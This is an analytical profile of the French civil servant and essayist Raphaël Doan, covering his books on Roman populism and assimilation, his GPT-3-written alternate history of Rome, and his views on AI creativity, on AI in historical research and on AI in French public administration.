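# Raphaël Doan: classicist, French civil servant and essayist on AI

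## Classical training, public service and the first history books

Raphaël Doan is a French senior civil servant and essayist. He trained in classics, published a book on Roman populism in 2019 and one on the history of assimilation in 2021, and then turned to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. He was drawn in by language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next.

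Although a classicist by training, Doan has an audience for his views on how AI will affect the state and the economy, partly because he took an early interest in it. He was experimenting with language models before ChatGPT came out, and used AI to write and illustrate *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté* (2023), an alternative history of Rome. His experience as a civil servant also helps to explain why a French Senate delegation questioned him about AI in public services and why his name is on a 2025 policy paper about AI infrastructure in Europe.

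### Education and posts

Doan attended the École normale supérieure (ENS), a selective school that trains scholars and teachers, and the École nationale d'administration (ENA), which trained France's senior civil servants until the Institut national du service public replaced it in 2022. He also has a degree in classical literature. These details come from a biography by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank that has published his work on AI. The biography doesn't include dates for his studies.

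It also does not specify whether the degree is the agrégation, a competitive national examination in a single subject. The agrégation leads to teaching posts in secondary schools and is prestigious in academic life, and many ENS students sit it. The host of *Using AI to tell history*, a podcast interview with Doan (2025), calls him a teacher of classical literature, which would fit an agrégation but does not establish that he has one.

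The same podcast host calls Doan a magistrate, as does Joachim Imad in *L'assimilation et le modèle républicain français*, a review of the 2021 book. The French word is broader than the English one, covering judges and public prosecutors in the ordinary courts and judges in the administrative courts, who hear complaints against public authorities. Neither the host nor Imad names a court, and the biographies that call Doan a senior civil servant do not name a post, so his exact position remains unclear.

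At the ENA, Doan studied *légistique*, the drafting of laws, decrees and regulations, which he mentions when discussing what language models could do for the state. He has also remarked that a historian of the Second World War may have too many archives, while an ancient historian has trouble finding any source at all. People who work with so little evidence tend to rely on comparison, as both of his early books do. The profile *Raphaël Doan* by PCA-STREAM, the architecture firm that produced the podcast, describes his works as bringing antiquity into dialogue with the present.

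### *Quand Rome inventait le populisme*

Les Éditions du Cerf published Doan's *Quand Rome inventait le populisme* ("When Rome Invented Populism") in Paris in 2019. At 173 pages, with a two-page bibliography, it has the format of an essay rather than a research monograph. Its Library of Congress number places it among works on the fall of the Roman Republic, roughly from 133 BC to the rule of Augustus.

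The tribunes are the obvious place to look for Roman populists. The common people elected these officers each year, and they could veto public business and put bills directly to a popular assembly. From 133 BC onward, a series of ambitious tribunes used these powers against the Senate, the council of former magistrates that in practice ran the state. They offered land, cheap grain and protection from aristocratic courts. Romans called such politicians *populares*, a word their enemies used with some contempt.

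The title claims that something in Roman politics is rightly called populism, and that populism began there. It does not define populism, and most of the argument depends on the definition.

Others had made the comparison before Doan. In 2018 Vittorio Bufacchi, in global-e's *Populism and the Politically Excluded*, disagreed with Daniele Archibugi and Marco Cellini, two writers on contemporary populism, about where populism comes from. He argued that it is far older than liberal democracy, using Publius Clodius as his example.

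Clodius came from one of Rome's grandest patrician families, and since patricians could not be tribunes, he arranged for a plebeian to adopt him. As tribune in 58 BC, he made the grain ration free for citizens in the city. He also brought back the neighbourhood associations that the Senate had banned a few years earlier, which gave him an organised following on the streets. He then passed a law against anyone who had put citizens to death without trial. The law was aimed at Cicero, who as consul had executed a group of conspirators on the Senate's advice, and Cicero went into exile.

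Much of this looks familiar: an aristocrat who speaks for ordinary people, a material benefit, a hated member of the establishment, and a crowd. If populism is a style of politics that sets the people against an elite, Clodius easily counts as a populist.

Many political scientists define populism more narrowly, as a reaction against representative government in which a leader claims to speak for the people better than their elected representatives do. Rome had no representatives in this sense. Citizens voted on laws in person, and a tribune who took a bill to the assembly was acting within the constitution. By the narrow definition, Clodius was not a populist because he had no representative government to oppose, and calling him one projects a modern institution onto Rome. This is a standard complaint about books that apply present-day categories to antiquity, and whether it is true of Doan's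 book depends on which definition his comparison uses.

The title's claim that Rome *invented* populism is open to question, because Athens had popular leaders whom their critics called demagogues more than three centuries before Clodius. The claim could still be defended if populism needs a settled elite to attack, since Rome had the Senate and democratic Athens had no council of comparable power. Otherwise, "invented" looks like an exaggeration for the sake of the title.

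A critic could use a later remark of Doan's against the book. In the 2025 interview, he explains his fascination with the past by saying that even three centuries back one is in a different world, with all its moral and aesthetic codes changed. If so, a nineteenth-century political term should fit the first century BC poorly. A historian can still believe both that Romans lived by alien codes and that anger at an elite works in much the same way everywhere. But the second belief needs evidence of a shared mechanism in specific laws and speeches, and a list of resemblances is not enough.

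### *Le Rêve de l'assimilation*

The second book, *Le Rêve de l'assimilation* ("The Dream of Assimilation", Passés composés, 2021), defends assimilation, a word that many French politicians had come to avoid. President Emmanuel Macron told *L'Express* in December 2020 that it was a very problematic notion to find in the civil code. Doan wants France to embrace it openly again. Imad, director of the think tank Fondation Res Publica, reviewed the book at length and with enthusiasm, and disputed none of it.

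Doan defines assimilation as a social process that makes the members of a group more or less alike in language, culture and politics. For newcomers or conquered peoples, this means adopting the culture of the host society or ruling power to the point of belonging to it. Assimilation goes further than integration, which in current French usage can mean little more than having a job and obeying the law. It also presupposes a majority culture with some non-negotiable principles.

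Multiculturalism assumes the opposite, that a society can do without a dominant culture and that differences between groups enrich it. Doan disputes the usual argument for it, that it leaves people free. He argues that the pressure to conform remains, because while the majority presses minorities to conform under assimilation, each minority presses its own members harder under multiculturalism. This is the best argument in the book, because it means multiculturalists cannot claim that they alone defend individual freedom. But it is an empirical claim that may be true of some communities and not others. It also leaves out another possibility, a state that protects individuals from both kinds of pressure without asking anyone to become culturally French.

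#### Greece, Rome and the end of an incentive

The history begins with the Greeks, although classical Greeks had no wish to assimilate anyone. They lived in small cities with fierce local loyalties and a fear of invaders, and assimilating foreigners requires seeing them as potential equals. Doan dates the change to Alexander the Great, who encouraged his peoples to mix, combined respect for local traditions with a largely Greek education, and took locals into the army and even onto his staff. Thirty thousand young Iranians served in a corps called the *epigonoi*, "the heirs". After Alexander's death, the Seleucid and Ptolemaic kings, who ruled much of his empire, continued to spread Greek culture. Historians have long argued about how much of this came from a vision of a merged people and how much from a shortage of soldiers, and the recruitment of the Iranians could support either view.

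Under the Romans, assimilation became routine. Doan names four instruments: the city, the army, the language and the cult. A provincial could live in a town laid out on the Roman model, serve in the army for decades alongside men from other provinces, do business in Latin and take part in the public sacrifices, after which little distinguished him from an Italian. Then, in Doan's account, large numbers of barbarians arrived and Rome gave them citizenship while asking for nothing in return. Everyone became legally Roman just as people stopped trying to adopt Roman ways. Doan concludes that the end of assimilation doomed Rome.

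As Imad reports it, this conclusion claims too much. The most famous grant of citizenship came in 212, when the emperor Caracalla gave it to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire. The western half lasted another two and a half centuries, and the eastern half, under the same edict, lasted until 1453. This timing counts against the idea that unearned citizenship was fatal, and other explanations (civil war, money, the Huns pushing other peoples across the frontier) are at least as plausible. A more modest version of the point holds up, and it is also the one relevant to modern naturalisation. While citizenship was a reward, provincials had a reason to become Roman, and an empire that grants it in advance loses that incentive.

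#### France from Louis XIV to the questionnaires of the 1930s

Doan also looks at the Arab conquests and the first centuries of Islam, the United States before the 1960s and 1970s, and Japan from the Meiji era to 1945. Two chapters cover France, and Imad thinks they are the richest.

Under the monarchy, the term for assimilation was *francisation*, making people French. Louis XIV's government applied it to newly annexed provinces such as Alsace and Roussillon by promoting the French language and Catholicism, educating local elites and campaigning against local customary law. Overseas it mostly failed. The minister Colbert wanted administrators in Canada to turn Native Americans into Frenchmen, but they soon gave up. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, slaveholders successfully pressed for rules to prevent assimilation.

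The French Revolution provided a theory of assimilation, in which the nation is a political community rather than an ethnic one and any foreigner can become French. Napoleon applied this abroad even to small customs, and his administration in Turin ended card games and suppers in the opera boxes. At home he revived the Grand Sanhedrin, an assembly of Jewish leaders, and by Doan's account France under him did more to assimilate Jews than any other country. Doan attributes Napoleon's restoration of slavery in the Caribbean to strategy rather than hostility toward assimilating overseas peoples. His argument relies too heavily on that motive, because slavery excludes people from the nation whatever the ruler intends.

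The French state first tried out assimilation on the French themselves, and the policy's great period was the Third Republic (1870–1940). Until the end of the nineteenth century, half the population did not speak French. Compulsory schooling, military service and a common law changed that, for Breton peasants and the children of immigrants alike. Teachers scolded pupils for speaking dialect and replaced local proverbs with national ones.

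Between the wars, as immigration rose and naturalisation became easier, officials wrote assimilation into administrative procedure. The circular implementing the nationality law of 10 August 1927 contains the first explicit mention of assimilation in the law of mainland France. Application forms became very detailed, and officials checked that applicants had broken with their country of origin and kept mostly French company. In Indochina in the 1930s, they asked whether a candidate went to French-style cinemas, dressed in the French manner and showed "French politeness". Doan regards the legislation of these years as the most deliberate and meticulous effort anyone has made to push foreigners to assimilate.

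#### Is assimilation the opposite of racism?

The main disagreement emerges in the Indochinese questions. Doan holds that assimilation and racism are incompatible. In his view, assimilating people requires ignoring their origins and appearance and assuming that anyone can become French in mind and manners. Racist societies do the opposite and hinder assimilation. His examples are the segregation of Black Americans and the French Antilles, where planters stopped the people under their control from taking Western names or wearing Western clothes. Imad goes further and calls assimilation inherently humanist and anti-racist.

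The sociologist Abdellali Hajjat had covered much of the French material nine years earlier, in *Les Frontières de l'« identité nationale »*, and took a much darker view. In *Les contours de l'assimilation*, Mazouz (2012) says that Hajjat combines a history of assimilation as a category with fieldwork on present-day naturalisation procedures, and follows the idea as it moved back and forth between France and its colonies. In Mazouz's summary, the racialisation of the national order connects the two settings, meaning that race came to shape who counted as belonging to the nation. On this reading, the Indochinese questionnaire was part of colonial rule, since a French official decided whether a colonial subject's manners were good enough, a test that nobody born French in Lyon had to pass.

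Doan can reply that people could at least pass the questionnaire, and that a regime that believed in fixed races would not have printed it. This is a fair reply to the crudest version of the charge. But his own examples make it hard to assign assimilation and racism to different societies. His book describes the United States as a country that assimilated people and also used segregation to prevent assimilation, and it did both in the same decades, to different groups. Japan is a harder case because the state demanded that Koreans assimilate while denying them equality. In 1940 its government pressed Koreans to take Japanese-style names, yet Koreans living in Korea elected nobody to the parliament in Tokyo. Doan's rule therefore works for a particular group at a particular moment, when the state actually grants full membership to those who conform. It does not show that a policy is free of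 racism because a government calls it assimilation.

#### The retreat since the 1970s, and what Doan wants

Doan treats the Vichy regime, with its anti-Jewish laws and its withdrawal of citizenship, as an anti-assimilationist interruption, and dates the real break to the 1970s and 1980s. The break had several causes. The economy slowed, and the state saw little point in assimilating workers it expected to leave. Opinion shifted toward individualism, both within the administration and outside it, and some thinkers reduced assimilation to a command of French. France had lost its colonial empire, and more immigrants were coming from North Africa, whose culture many in France considered too different for assimilation to work. Imad adds the rise in immigration, citing 276,000 residence permits in 2019, up from 205,000 in 2013. Those figures may be relevant to how hard assimilation would be today,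 but they are too recent to explain a change that happened decades earlier.

The word "assimilation" remained in French law, but its meaning narrowed. Candidates for naturalisation must now accept general principles such as equality between the sexes, and officials no longer check how French their daily lives are. In 2019 France naturalised about 112,000 people and refused thirteen for "lack of assimilation", in cases involving polygamy, domestic violence or the full-face veil. Politicians meanwhile adopted the term "integration", which got its own ministry in 1991, and some later switched to "inclusion". Doan notes that the practice of assimilation did not disappear entirely. The 2004 law on religious dress in schools and the 2010 ban on covering the face in public both make sense as assimilation, though the authorities do not defend them in those terms.

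Doan concludes that France should openly pursue assimilation again. He appeals to the country's universalist tradition and to public opinion, citing a 2011 poll in which 80% of respondents wanted immigrants to adapt and blend into society instead of keeping their particular traditions. The poll is weaker support than it looks, because it offered only two options. A respondent who only wanted newcomers to learn French and obey the law, which Doan calls integration, would probably have picked the first. Imad's account of the conclusion also describes few measures, so it is hard to tell whether Doan would bring back anything like the forms of 1927 or would be content with a change in how schools and ministers talk.

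Yolande Jansen, a political theorist in Amsterdam, doubts that such a policy could do what its supporters hope. Jansen argues that bringing religious and ethnic minorities into a supposedly neutral secular public sphere can create and prolong the distinctions it was meant to remove. Jansen draws on the experience of French Jews in the late nineteenth century, partly through Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. A family could adopt the language, dress and tastes of the society around it, but others would still notice how well it had assimilated. Jansen instead proposes a self-critical multiculturalism that does not treat groups as fixed.

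This argument predicts that assimilation can fail even when newcomers do everything asked of them. It is a general argument, not a reply to Doan, but it challenges his book where it is most vulnerable. Imad's list of successes, from Marie Curie to Joséphine Baker, is little help here, since exceptional talent gets people accepted under almost any policy. Doan would have better evidence in the descendants of the Italians and Poles who came to France between the wars, most of whom nobody now considers foreign. Jansen could cite the French Jews of 1940, who had done what the Republic asked of them but whom the Vichy government still singled out by law.

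## Writing history with AI, and whether AI can create

Doan had already written about Roman populism and assimilation when he discovered GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and few people outside the field had seen a machine write a coherent page. Doan thought GPT-3 was "a really crazy tool", because for the first time something other than a human could produce text, and he thought it would be fun to make a book with it.

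The obstacle was that GPT-3 made things up. It wrote whatever was likely to come next, so a sentence about a Roman consul could be plausible but false. Doan found this especially troublesome when his request included historical details, as a historian's requests usually do. So he settled on a uchronia, a story of how history might have gone had one event been different, in which invented events would not matter.

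The philosopher Charles Renouvier invented alternate history in the second half of the nineteenth century, as Roy explains in *Aux origines de l'uchronie*. Renouvier also started from Rome, imagining a western empire in which Christianity does not prevail. Doan thinks writing alternate history resembles ordinary historical work, because a historian who explains why the First World War broke out also asks, usually implicitly, whether it could have been avoided.

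### *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté*

The book starts from a real device that Hero of Alexandria, a Greek engineer, described in the first century AD. It was a hollow sphere that spun as steam escaped from two bent pipes, but it was too weak to do any work. In the book the machine is a little more powerful, the emperor Nero sees it, and the industrial revolution begins some seventeen centuries early.

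"A little more powerful" understates the difference. The engines that pumped water out of British mines in the eighteenth century worked on another principle, with a piston in a cylinder, and needed good metalwork and plenty of coal. Many economic historians also think British employers bought engines because wages were high and coal was cheap; a Roman landowner with slaves had less reason to buy one.

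Each chapter opens with fiction, most of it written by GPT-3, followed by commentary that Doan wrote without AI. According to a detailed review by Juliette Filiol, a school librarian, he used a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003 for the text, and DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion for the pictures. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in the same week as ChatGPT, in November 2022. Doan preferred text-davinci-003 because it showed some originality, whereas ChatGPT favoured relevance and consistency.

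Doan told the model to write as a historian, an economist, a screenwriter or a great novelist, depending on the passage. The results were often better if he first told it that it was the world's best historian of ancient Rome. Doan jokes that self-confidence is the key to success even for computers. A plainer explanation is that the model continues whatever text it has, and text that follows an expert's introduction tends to be better.

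The first chapter covers steam and then electricity, whose Roman pioneer reminded Filiol of Bill Gates and Elon Musk. It includes a senator's letter, a passage in the manner of the novelist Petronius and a poem in the manner of Martial. In the second chapter, a Roman engineer invents the combustion engine, the position of women changes, and people worship a goddess called Technè. A social network, *agoraskopia*, also appears in this chapter, before the first computer. In the third chapter, the Romans give the slaves' work to automata, partly to prevent revolts. The computer (*abacus mechanicus*) then appears, along with a pocket-sized, rechargeable touch-screen device (*tabula calculans*).

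The last chapter covers relations between Rome and China, the worldwide spread of Latin and a global war involving an impostor. A timeline continues to AD 510, when the Romans build a self-aware AI called Romulus. Doan had argued two years earlier that the end of assimilation doomed Rome, but in this version the empire assimilates the whole world, at least in language.

The commentaries compare all this with what Romans really thought. In one, Doan recalls that some Romans disliked the Greek words entering Latin, much as some French people now dislike English ones. He replaces the Greek in Latin texts with English so that readers can hear the snobbery. He adds that Greek did not kill Latin, which changed from within into French, Italian and Spanish. Another commentary discusses the Roman preference for theory over practical application, an old explanation for why Rome had no industrial revolution.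 Archaeologists have since found enough Roman watermills and mining machinery to weaken that explanation.

Doan wanted pictures that looked like photographs from a museum catalogue, with computers and other modern objects among the antiquities. Image models do this well because so many photographs of ancient objects exist. Including a century, a material and the words "British Museum" in the prompt helps a lot. Frescoes and mosaics were harder. He also made scenes that look like film stills, and noticed that even basic models produce a recognisable Nero, which he found almost moving. But the best-known head of Nero, in the Capitoline Museums in Rome, is largely a seventeenth-century restoration, so the face in the pictures partly reflects a Baroque sculptor's idea of him.

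Doan is open about the weaknesses. Some of the model's ideas were historically plausible and others were not, and he selected with that in mind. The model also kept reverting to the real nineteenth century, so that the industrial revolution displaced the Roman setting. He deliberately left the flat style unchanged as a record of what the software could do at the time. He admits that choosing among its outputs already put something of himself into the text.

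He can defend the nineteenth-century copying on the grounds that a working steam engine might lead to railways wherever it appeared, and railways to faster communication and perhaps to political change. This is convincing for railways but much less so for a pocket touch screen. The copying also limits what readers can learn from the story about which parts of the industrial revolution had to happen and which depended on eighteenth-century Britain. If a model reproduces the real sequence because it was trained on accounts of it, the result is not evidence either way, so readers have to rely on Doan's commentaries on that question.

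Filiol was very impressed and finished the book in less than a day. The reviewer for Médiadix, a training centre for librarians at Paris Nanterre University, was less enthusiastic, though the review appeared as a *Coup de cœur*, or recommendation. The reviewer found the story tiring from halfway through, as the Romans invent electricity, radio and the aeroplane with little to connect them, and noticed that the model's text balances the good and bad effects of every invention, like a pupil's school essay. The reviewer preferred the pictures, especially one of the Colosseum lit by electricity.

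According to PCA-STREAM, the book was published as "the first history book written and illustrated with artificial intelligence". That description overstates the AI's role, because Doan wrote the history himself and the AI's text is not history. Médiadix gives the book a shelfmark for French fiction.

Other people had already written fiction with older models. The artist Grégory Chatonsky (2023) describes using GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, for a story about someone who dies and remembers possible lives as humanity nears extinction. He steered the model by feeding it texts, and its suggestions, which he calls idiotic and brilliant, changed his plot and his intentions. Doan kept the model's text separate from his own, which probably made the story duller but lets the reader see what the model could do.

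### Vestigia, Napoleon and the time machine

In January 2023, four months before the book appeared, Doan founded Vestigia with Arthur Chevallier, who has written several books on Napoleon, and the historian Baptiste Roger-Lacan. PCA-STREAM describes it as a laboratory that explores how new technologies, especially AI, can renew the discovery of history.

Doan has also helped to make a model that talks like Napoleon by fine-tuning an existing one. A language model first trains on a large, general collection of text. Thomas Schiex, a researcher at the French agricultural institute INRAE, puts its size at more than 45 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 450,000 years of reading at twelve hours a day. At each step, the model scores each of the about 100,000 tokens that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next scores higher.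 Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller collection, here Napoleon's speeches. The model keeps its general command of French, but its scores shift towards the words Napoleon would have used.

Doan says the AI speaks as Napoleon would have spoken but can't say what he would have thought. When people asked it about the footballer Kylian Mbappé or about smoothies, it ended up talking about Austerlitz or Waterloo.

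Much of this is due to the method. Every sentence of a speech carries the speaker's rhythm and vocabulary, so the training includes thousands of examples of them, while a particular opinion may come up only once. Speeches are also a poor guide to what a politician thinks. Napoleon gave his to impress soldiers and the public, and a historian who wanted to know his views would probably start with his letters.

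If he did it again, Doan would use retrieval, in which a search program looks through a chosen collection, such as Napoleon's texts and the biographies, and adds the most relevant passages to the question before the model answers. The search usually works by meaning. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists, and then picks the ones closest to the question. The model writes using those passages, which a reader can check. Doan thinks a short paragraph can still mislead without its wider context, so he wants the model to have the "big picture" too. Retrieval also can't find Napoleon's opinion on subjects he never wrote about, such as smoothies.

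His most ambitious plan is a series of historical simulations built with video-game technology. He would love to know what it was like to live in Rome, or in eighth-century Paris, and he thinks no other medium can get as close to that experience. The *Assassin's Creed* games already reconstruct historical places, but as settings for action. Doan wants something more like a flight simulator, whose only purpose is to be a "time machine". AI would speed up parts of the work but would not be central to it.

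The comparison with flight has a weak point, because engineers can check a simulator against a real aircraft, but nobody can check a simulated Roman street against the real one. Much of it, including the gestures, accents and noise, would be guesswork that looks as real as the excavated walls. Players would need some way to tell the guesses from the evidence, whereas readers of a uchronia know that the story is invented.

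### New tools for historians

Doan is more cautious about historians' everyday work. He expects AI to join the tools they already have, not to replace anything. For recent periods, where the archives are too big to read, software that searches by meaning can find documents that don't contain the historian's keyword. For older periods, he is more interested in sources that nobody could read before or had time to read.

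His first example is the medieval administrative archive of Notre-Dame cathedral. The handwriting is hard to read, even for medievalists, and transcribing it all might take several doctoral students years. Medievalists launched a project to scan the manuscripts and transcribe them with AI, which Doan says takes hours or days. That estimate covers only the software's work. People usually have to transcribe sample pages by hand to train the software on an unfamiliar script, and specialists still have to correct the results.

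*« Bulliot, Bibracte et moi »* (Girard, 2025) describes such an arrangement for the excavation archives of Bibracte, a Gaulish town in Burgundy. AI supports participants as they transcribe the documents together. The technology is also spreading well beyond manuscripts, and Culture & Recherche's *Recherche et intelligence artificielle* (2024) covers its use in fields from archaeology to museums. At the Sorbonne, *Fabriquer l'Empire* (Caseau, 2026) proposes using AI to study how Byzantine workshops physically made their coins, which remains little known.

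Doan's other example is the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition to read charred papyrus rolls without opening them. The eruption of AD 79 charred hundreds of these rolls in a villa at Herculaneum, and they crumble when anyone tries to open them. The American technology entrepreneur Nat Friedman helped launch the competition in 2023. A scanner makes a detailed three-dimensional X-ray image of a roll. Researchers use software to trace the rolled-up sheet through the image and flatten it, and then use a model to look for faint signs of ink.

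In February 2024 the organisers awarded the main prize to three students who had recovered more than 2,000 letters of a Greek text about pleasure, probably by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. The text was about five per cent of a single roll. In January 2025 Doan predicted that researchers would probably decode hundreds of manuscripts in full in the coming years, which would require much faster progress. In May 2025 the organisers announced the title of a work in another roll, Philodemus's *On Vices*.

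The papyrus work uses AI very differently from Doan's book. The ink model only estimates whether a small patch of papyrus has ink on it. Its designers kept the patches small so that the model could not fill in the missing parts of letters. GPT-3's tendency to invent things suited an alternate history, but the same tendency would produce fake ancient literature if a model were reading a papyrus.

### From pastiche to creation

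In the January 2025 interview, Doan described the models as makers of pastiche, in text and in images, and defended pastiche as a genre. He cited Proust, who imitated Balzac, Flaubert and others in retelling the same news story, about a swindler who claimed to manufacture diamonds. Doan values the exercise because an imitator has to work out what makes up a style, or a way of seeing the world. This is a good account of what Proust learned from pastiche, but it is less clear who learns anything when a model does the imitating. Proust also said that pastiche helped him rid himself of other writers' styles so that he could return to his own.

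Eighteen months later, Doan (2026) published *Et l'IA créa* ("And AI Created"), an essay in the opinion magazine *Causeur*. He accepts that AI models are statistical algorithms trained on existing data, but disputes the claim that this makes them only "frozen knowledge". In its introduction to the essay, the magazine points to new models that solve mathematical puzzles, write poems and have something like emotions, and urges artists to learn to coexist with this inventive force.

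Doan may have changed his examples more than his mind. In 2025 he was discussing a book made with software from 2022, while the essay concerns newer models. Still, a pastiche needs an original to imitate, and "creation" suggests something that needs no original. The emotions are a distraction here, since many people with strong feelings write bad poems, and a model could find a new proof without having any feelings.

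There are good arguments for the view that a model's knowledge is frozen. Basic training rewards a model for producing text that resembles the text it has seen. Alongside the view that models reason, Schiex presents the "stochastic parrots" view, associated with the researchers Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, that a model repeats and assembles arguments it has read, very plausibly but without understanding them. The variety in its output comes from chance, because the software picks somewhat randomly among high-scoring words. The quality comes from the person who keeps the good results and throws out the rest. Because there is so much training text, an idea that looks new may be one the reader has never met. Doan's own book is evidence for this view, since the model had a whole imaginary empire to invent and reproduced the nineteenth century in a Roman setting.

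Novelty alone does not refute this. In 1961 the poet Raymond Queneau published ten sonnets cut into strips, one line to a strip, which readers can combine into a hundred trillion poems. Almost any combination will be new, but nobody regards the strips of paper as its author. In an interview on artificial creativity from the publisher Les presses du réel, the interviewee objects that Queneau's device was predictable, while AI can endlessly produce things nobody has seen, some of which pass for human work. But storms also produce shapes nobody has seen. A counterexample would have to be new, valuable and hard to reach by recombining what was already in print.

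Two candidates for AI creation appeared in mathematics within four months of the essay. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is intractably hard. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

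On 24 November OpenAI released an AI proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that decades of work had lowered the known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2.

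These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge is frozen. A model that repeated the experts' expectations would have answered 2. Both results also have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so a lenient human editor cannot explain the success. Human proofs also combine known definitions and rules of inference, so a defender of the idea who dismissed the model's proofs on that ground would have to conclude that no mathematician has ever created anything.

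Doan is right about mathematics, but poems are a harder case. Besides training models to resemble existing text, developers now set them problems with checkable answers and reinforce the reasoning that solves them, which gives a model a way to go beyond its sources. No program can check a poem in this way. Developers can train a model on readers' preferences instead, but readers tend to prefer what they already know how to enjoy, which leads the model back towards pastiche.

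The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished creative work that explores the possibilities of a style from work that changes its rules. The Unique Games construction, as Moshkovitz describes it, looks closer to a change of rules. To make the same case for literature, Doan would need a poem that does something comparable.

Many artists object, more practically, that AI developers use cultural works without permission to train systems whose output then competes with those works. The French Sénat's *L'intelligence artificielle et la création* (2025) describes this as something close to an existential threat. Doan's appeal to Proust does not answer this objection, because Balzac and Flaubert were dead and nobody bought Proust's imitations in place of their novels. French copyright law has an exception for pastiche, but it protects the finished imitation, and the senators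 also object to the copying of works for training.

Two months after Doan's essay, *Causeur* published *Quand l'IA scie la branche sur laquelle sont assis les artistes* by the comics author Bernard Swysen (2026). Swysen holds that AI is sawing off the branch artists sit on and that the real danger is not that it will become more intelligent than us. If Doan is right that AI can create, artists are worse off than if he is wrong, because they can get away from a machine that only imitates if they do something new.

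In *C'était ça ou ne pas créer ?* (2026), the philosopher Jim Gabaret asks why using generative AI should be incompatible with artistic creation, when critics have long disputed the idea that an author has sole command of a work. He was writing after a novel came under suspicion of AI use, but his argument also fits *Si Rome n'avait pas chuté* quite well. Doan made an author's decisions, even where the sentences are not his, when he chose the premise, wrote the prompts, discarded the implausible turns and decided to leave the prose flat.

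## AI in the French state and in Europe's economy

Doan came to AI through history, but his two most developed public positions on it concern government and industrial policy. In the podcast interview of 30 January 2025, he argued that language models suit government because so much of its work consists of text. On 10 February, he and two co-authors called for hundreds of billions of euros of investment in Europe's AI infrastructure.

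### Can a language model apply the law?

Doan had already tried out the first argument on the Senate's foresight delegation, a group of senators who study long-term questions. Most of them did not use language models, so part of his task was to demonstrate one. He did not date the hearing in the interview, and no date appears in the public record. The delegation's report on taxes, benefits and fraud, *IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude* (Rambaud and Vermeillet, 2024), does not list him among the people the delegation heard.

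Doan observes that much of the state's work is writing, analysing and amending text. He rejects comparing the law, itself a text, to computer code that a classical algorithm (a program with fixed rules) could apply, because the law is always too vague and reality too varied. Language models, however, can work with the ordinary language of laws. He thinks they may one day draft good laws and decrees, and could help citizens understand them.

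Doan thinks the models don't have to be free of mistakes to be used in law. Some fields can't accept even a 1% chance of failure, but he argues that law doesn't need the rigour of nuclear physics, because magistrates and lawyers often make mistakes and courts differ on the same question. In January 2025 he thought the models were still too unreliable, but expected them to become reliable enough once engineers combined them with other software. He admitted that this expectation was based on intuition.

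Some parts of the law are precise enough for an ordinary program to apply. The French tax administration uses one to calculate income tax for about 40 million households, and published its source code in 2016. This works because most of income tax law is arithmetic. Rules that depend on a description are harder to program. For example, some benefits for single parents depend on whether the parent lives with a partner, and it takes judgement to decide whether someone who stays four nights a week counts as a live-in partner. Unlike an ordinary program, a language model can at least read the parent's file.

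In September 2025, the Prime Minister's office asked three government inspectorates to study what AI could do for productivity in French administration. Their report, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), partly supports Doan's claim about text. The inspectorates think the public sector depends more than business does on processing applications and drafting legal documents, tasks that generative AI may do well.

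But most public employees do something else. The inspectors used a method from the International Labour Organization, which had an AI rate 30,000 work tasks from 0 (no possibility of automation) to 1 (no human needed). By this method, 20% of French public officials have jobs exposed to AI, and 13% have jobs significantly exposed. Another 47% do work that AI barely affects, such as policing or teaching a class. Doan's premise therefore fits a ministry or a tax office much better than the state as a whole.

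The method puts judges in the barely exposed group, alongside firefighters. But judges spend much of the week reading files and writing judgments, so Doan's description of legal work seems more accurate here than the official classification. The inspectors themselves warn that the method omits some tasks, such as the marking that teachers do after class.

### Human error and machine error

Doan's argument is weakest where it infers from human error that machine error is acceptable. Courts can disagree without either being mistaken, since two readings of a vague clause may both be defensible, and a higher court can choose between them. A language model that cites a nonexistent judgment makes a different kind of error. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

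Human mistakes are also scattered. An official in Lyon may misread a rule that a colleague in Lille reads correctly, but if both rely on the same model, they will probably make the same mistake. The French family allowances fund pays benefits to more than 13 million households, so one wrong decision per hundred households would mean more than 130,000 mistakes, probably concentrated on the same sorts of claimant.

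Something like this happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm that took nationality into account. Officials reviewed the files it flagged but could not see why it had flagged them, so their review gave parents little protection. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

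In 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether statutes respect the constitution, accepted automated administrative decisions under certain conditions. The administration must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to their case. It can't rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules. The statute under review also barred fully automated rulings on administrative appeals. A language model whose training has ended does not revise its rules, so it may satisfy the condition on self-revising algorithms. The duty to explain is harder to meet, because nobody can yet translate the billions of numbers inside a model into rules that a claimant could dispute.

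A model can write out reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Doan could reply that the same is true of judges, and that an appeal court examines the written judgment, not the judge's mind. This is a good reply when a judge has read, corrected and signed the model's draft, because the judge has then taken responsibility for the reasons. Nobody has taken that responsibility if the decision is issued unread.

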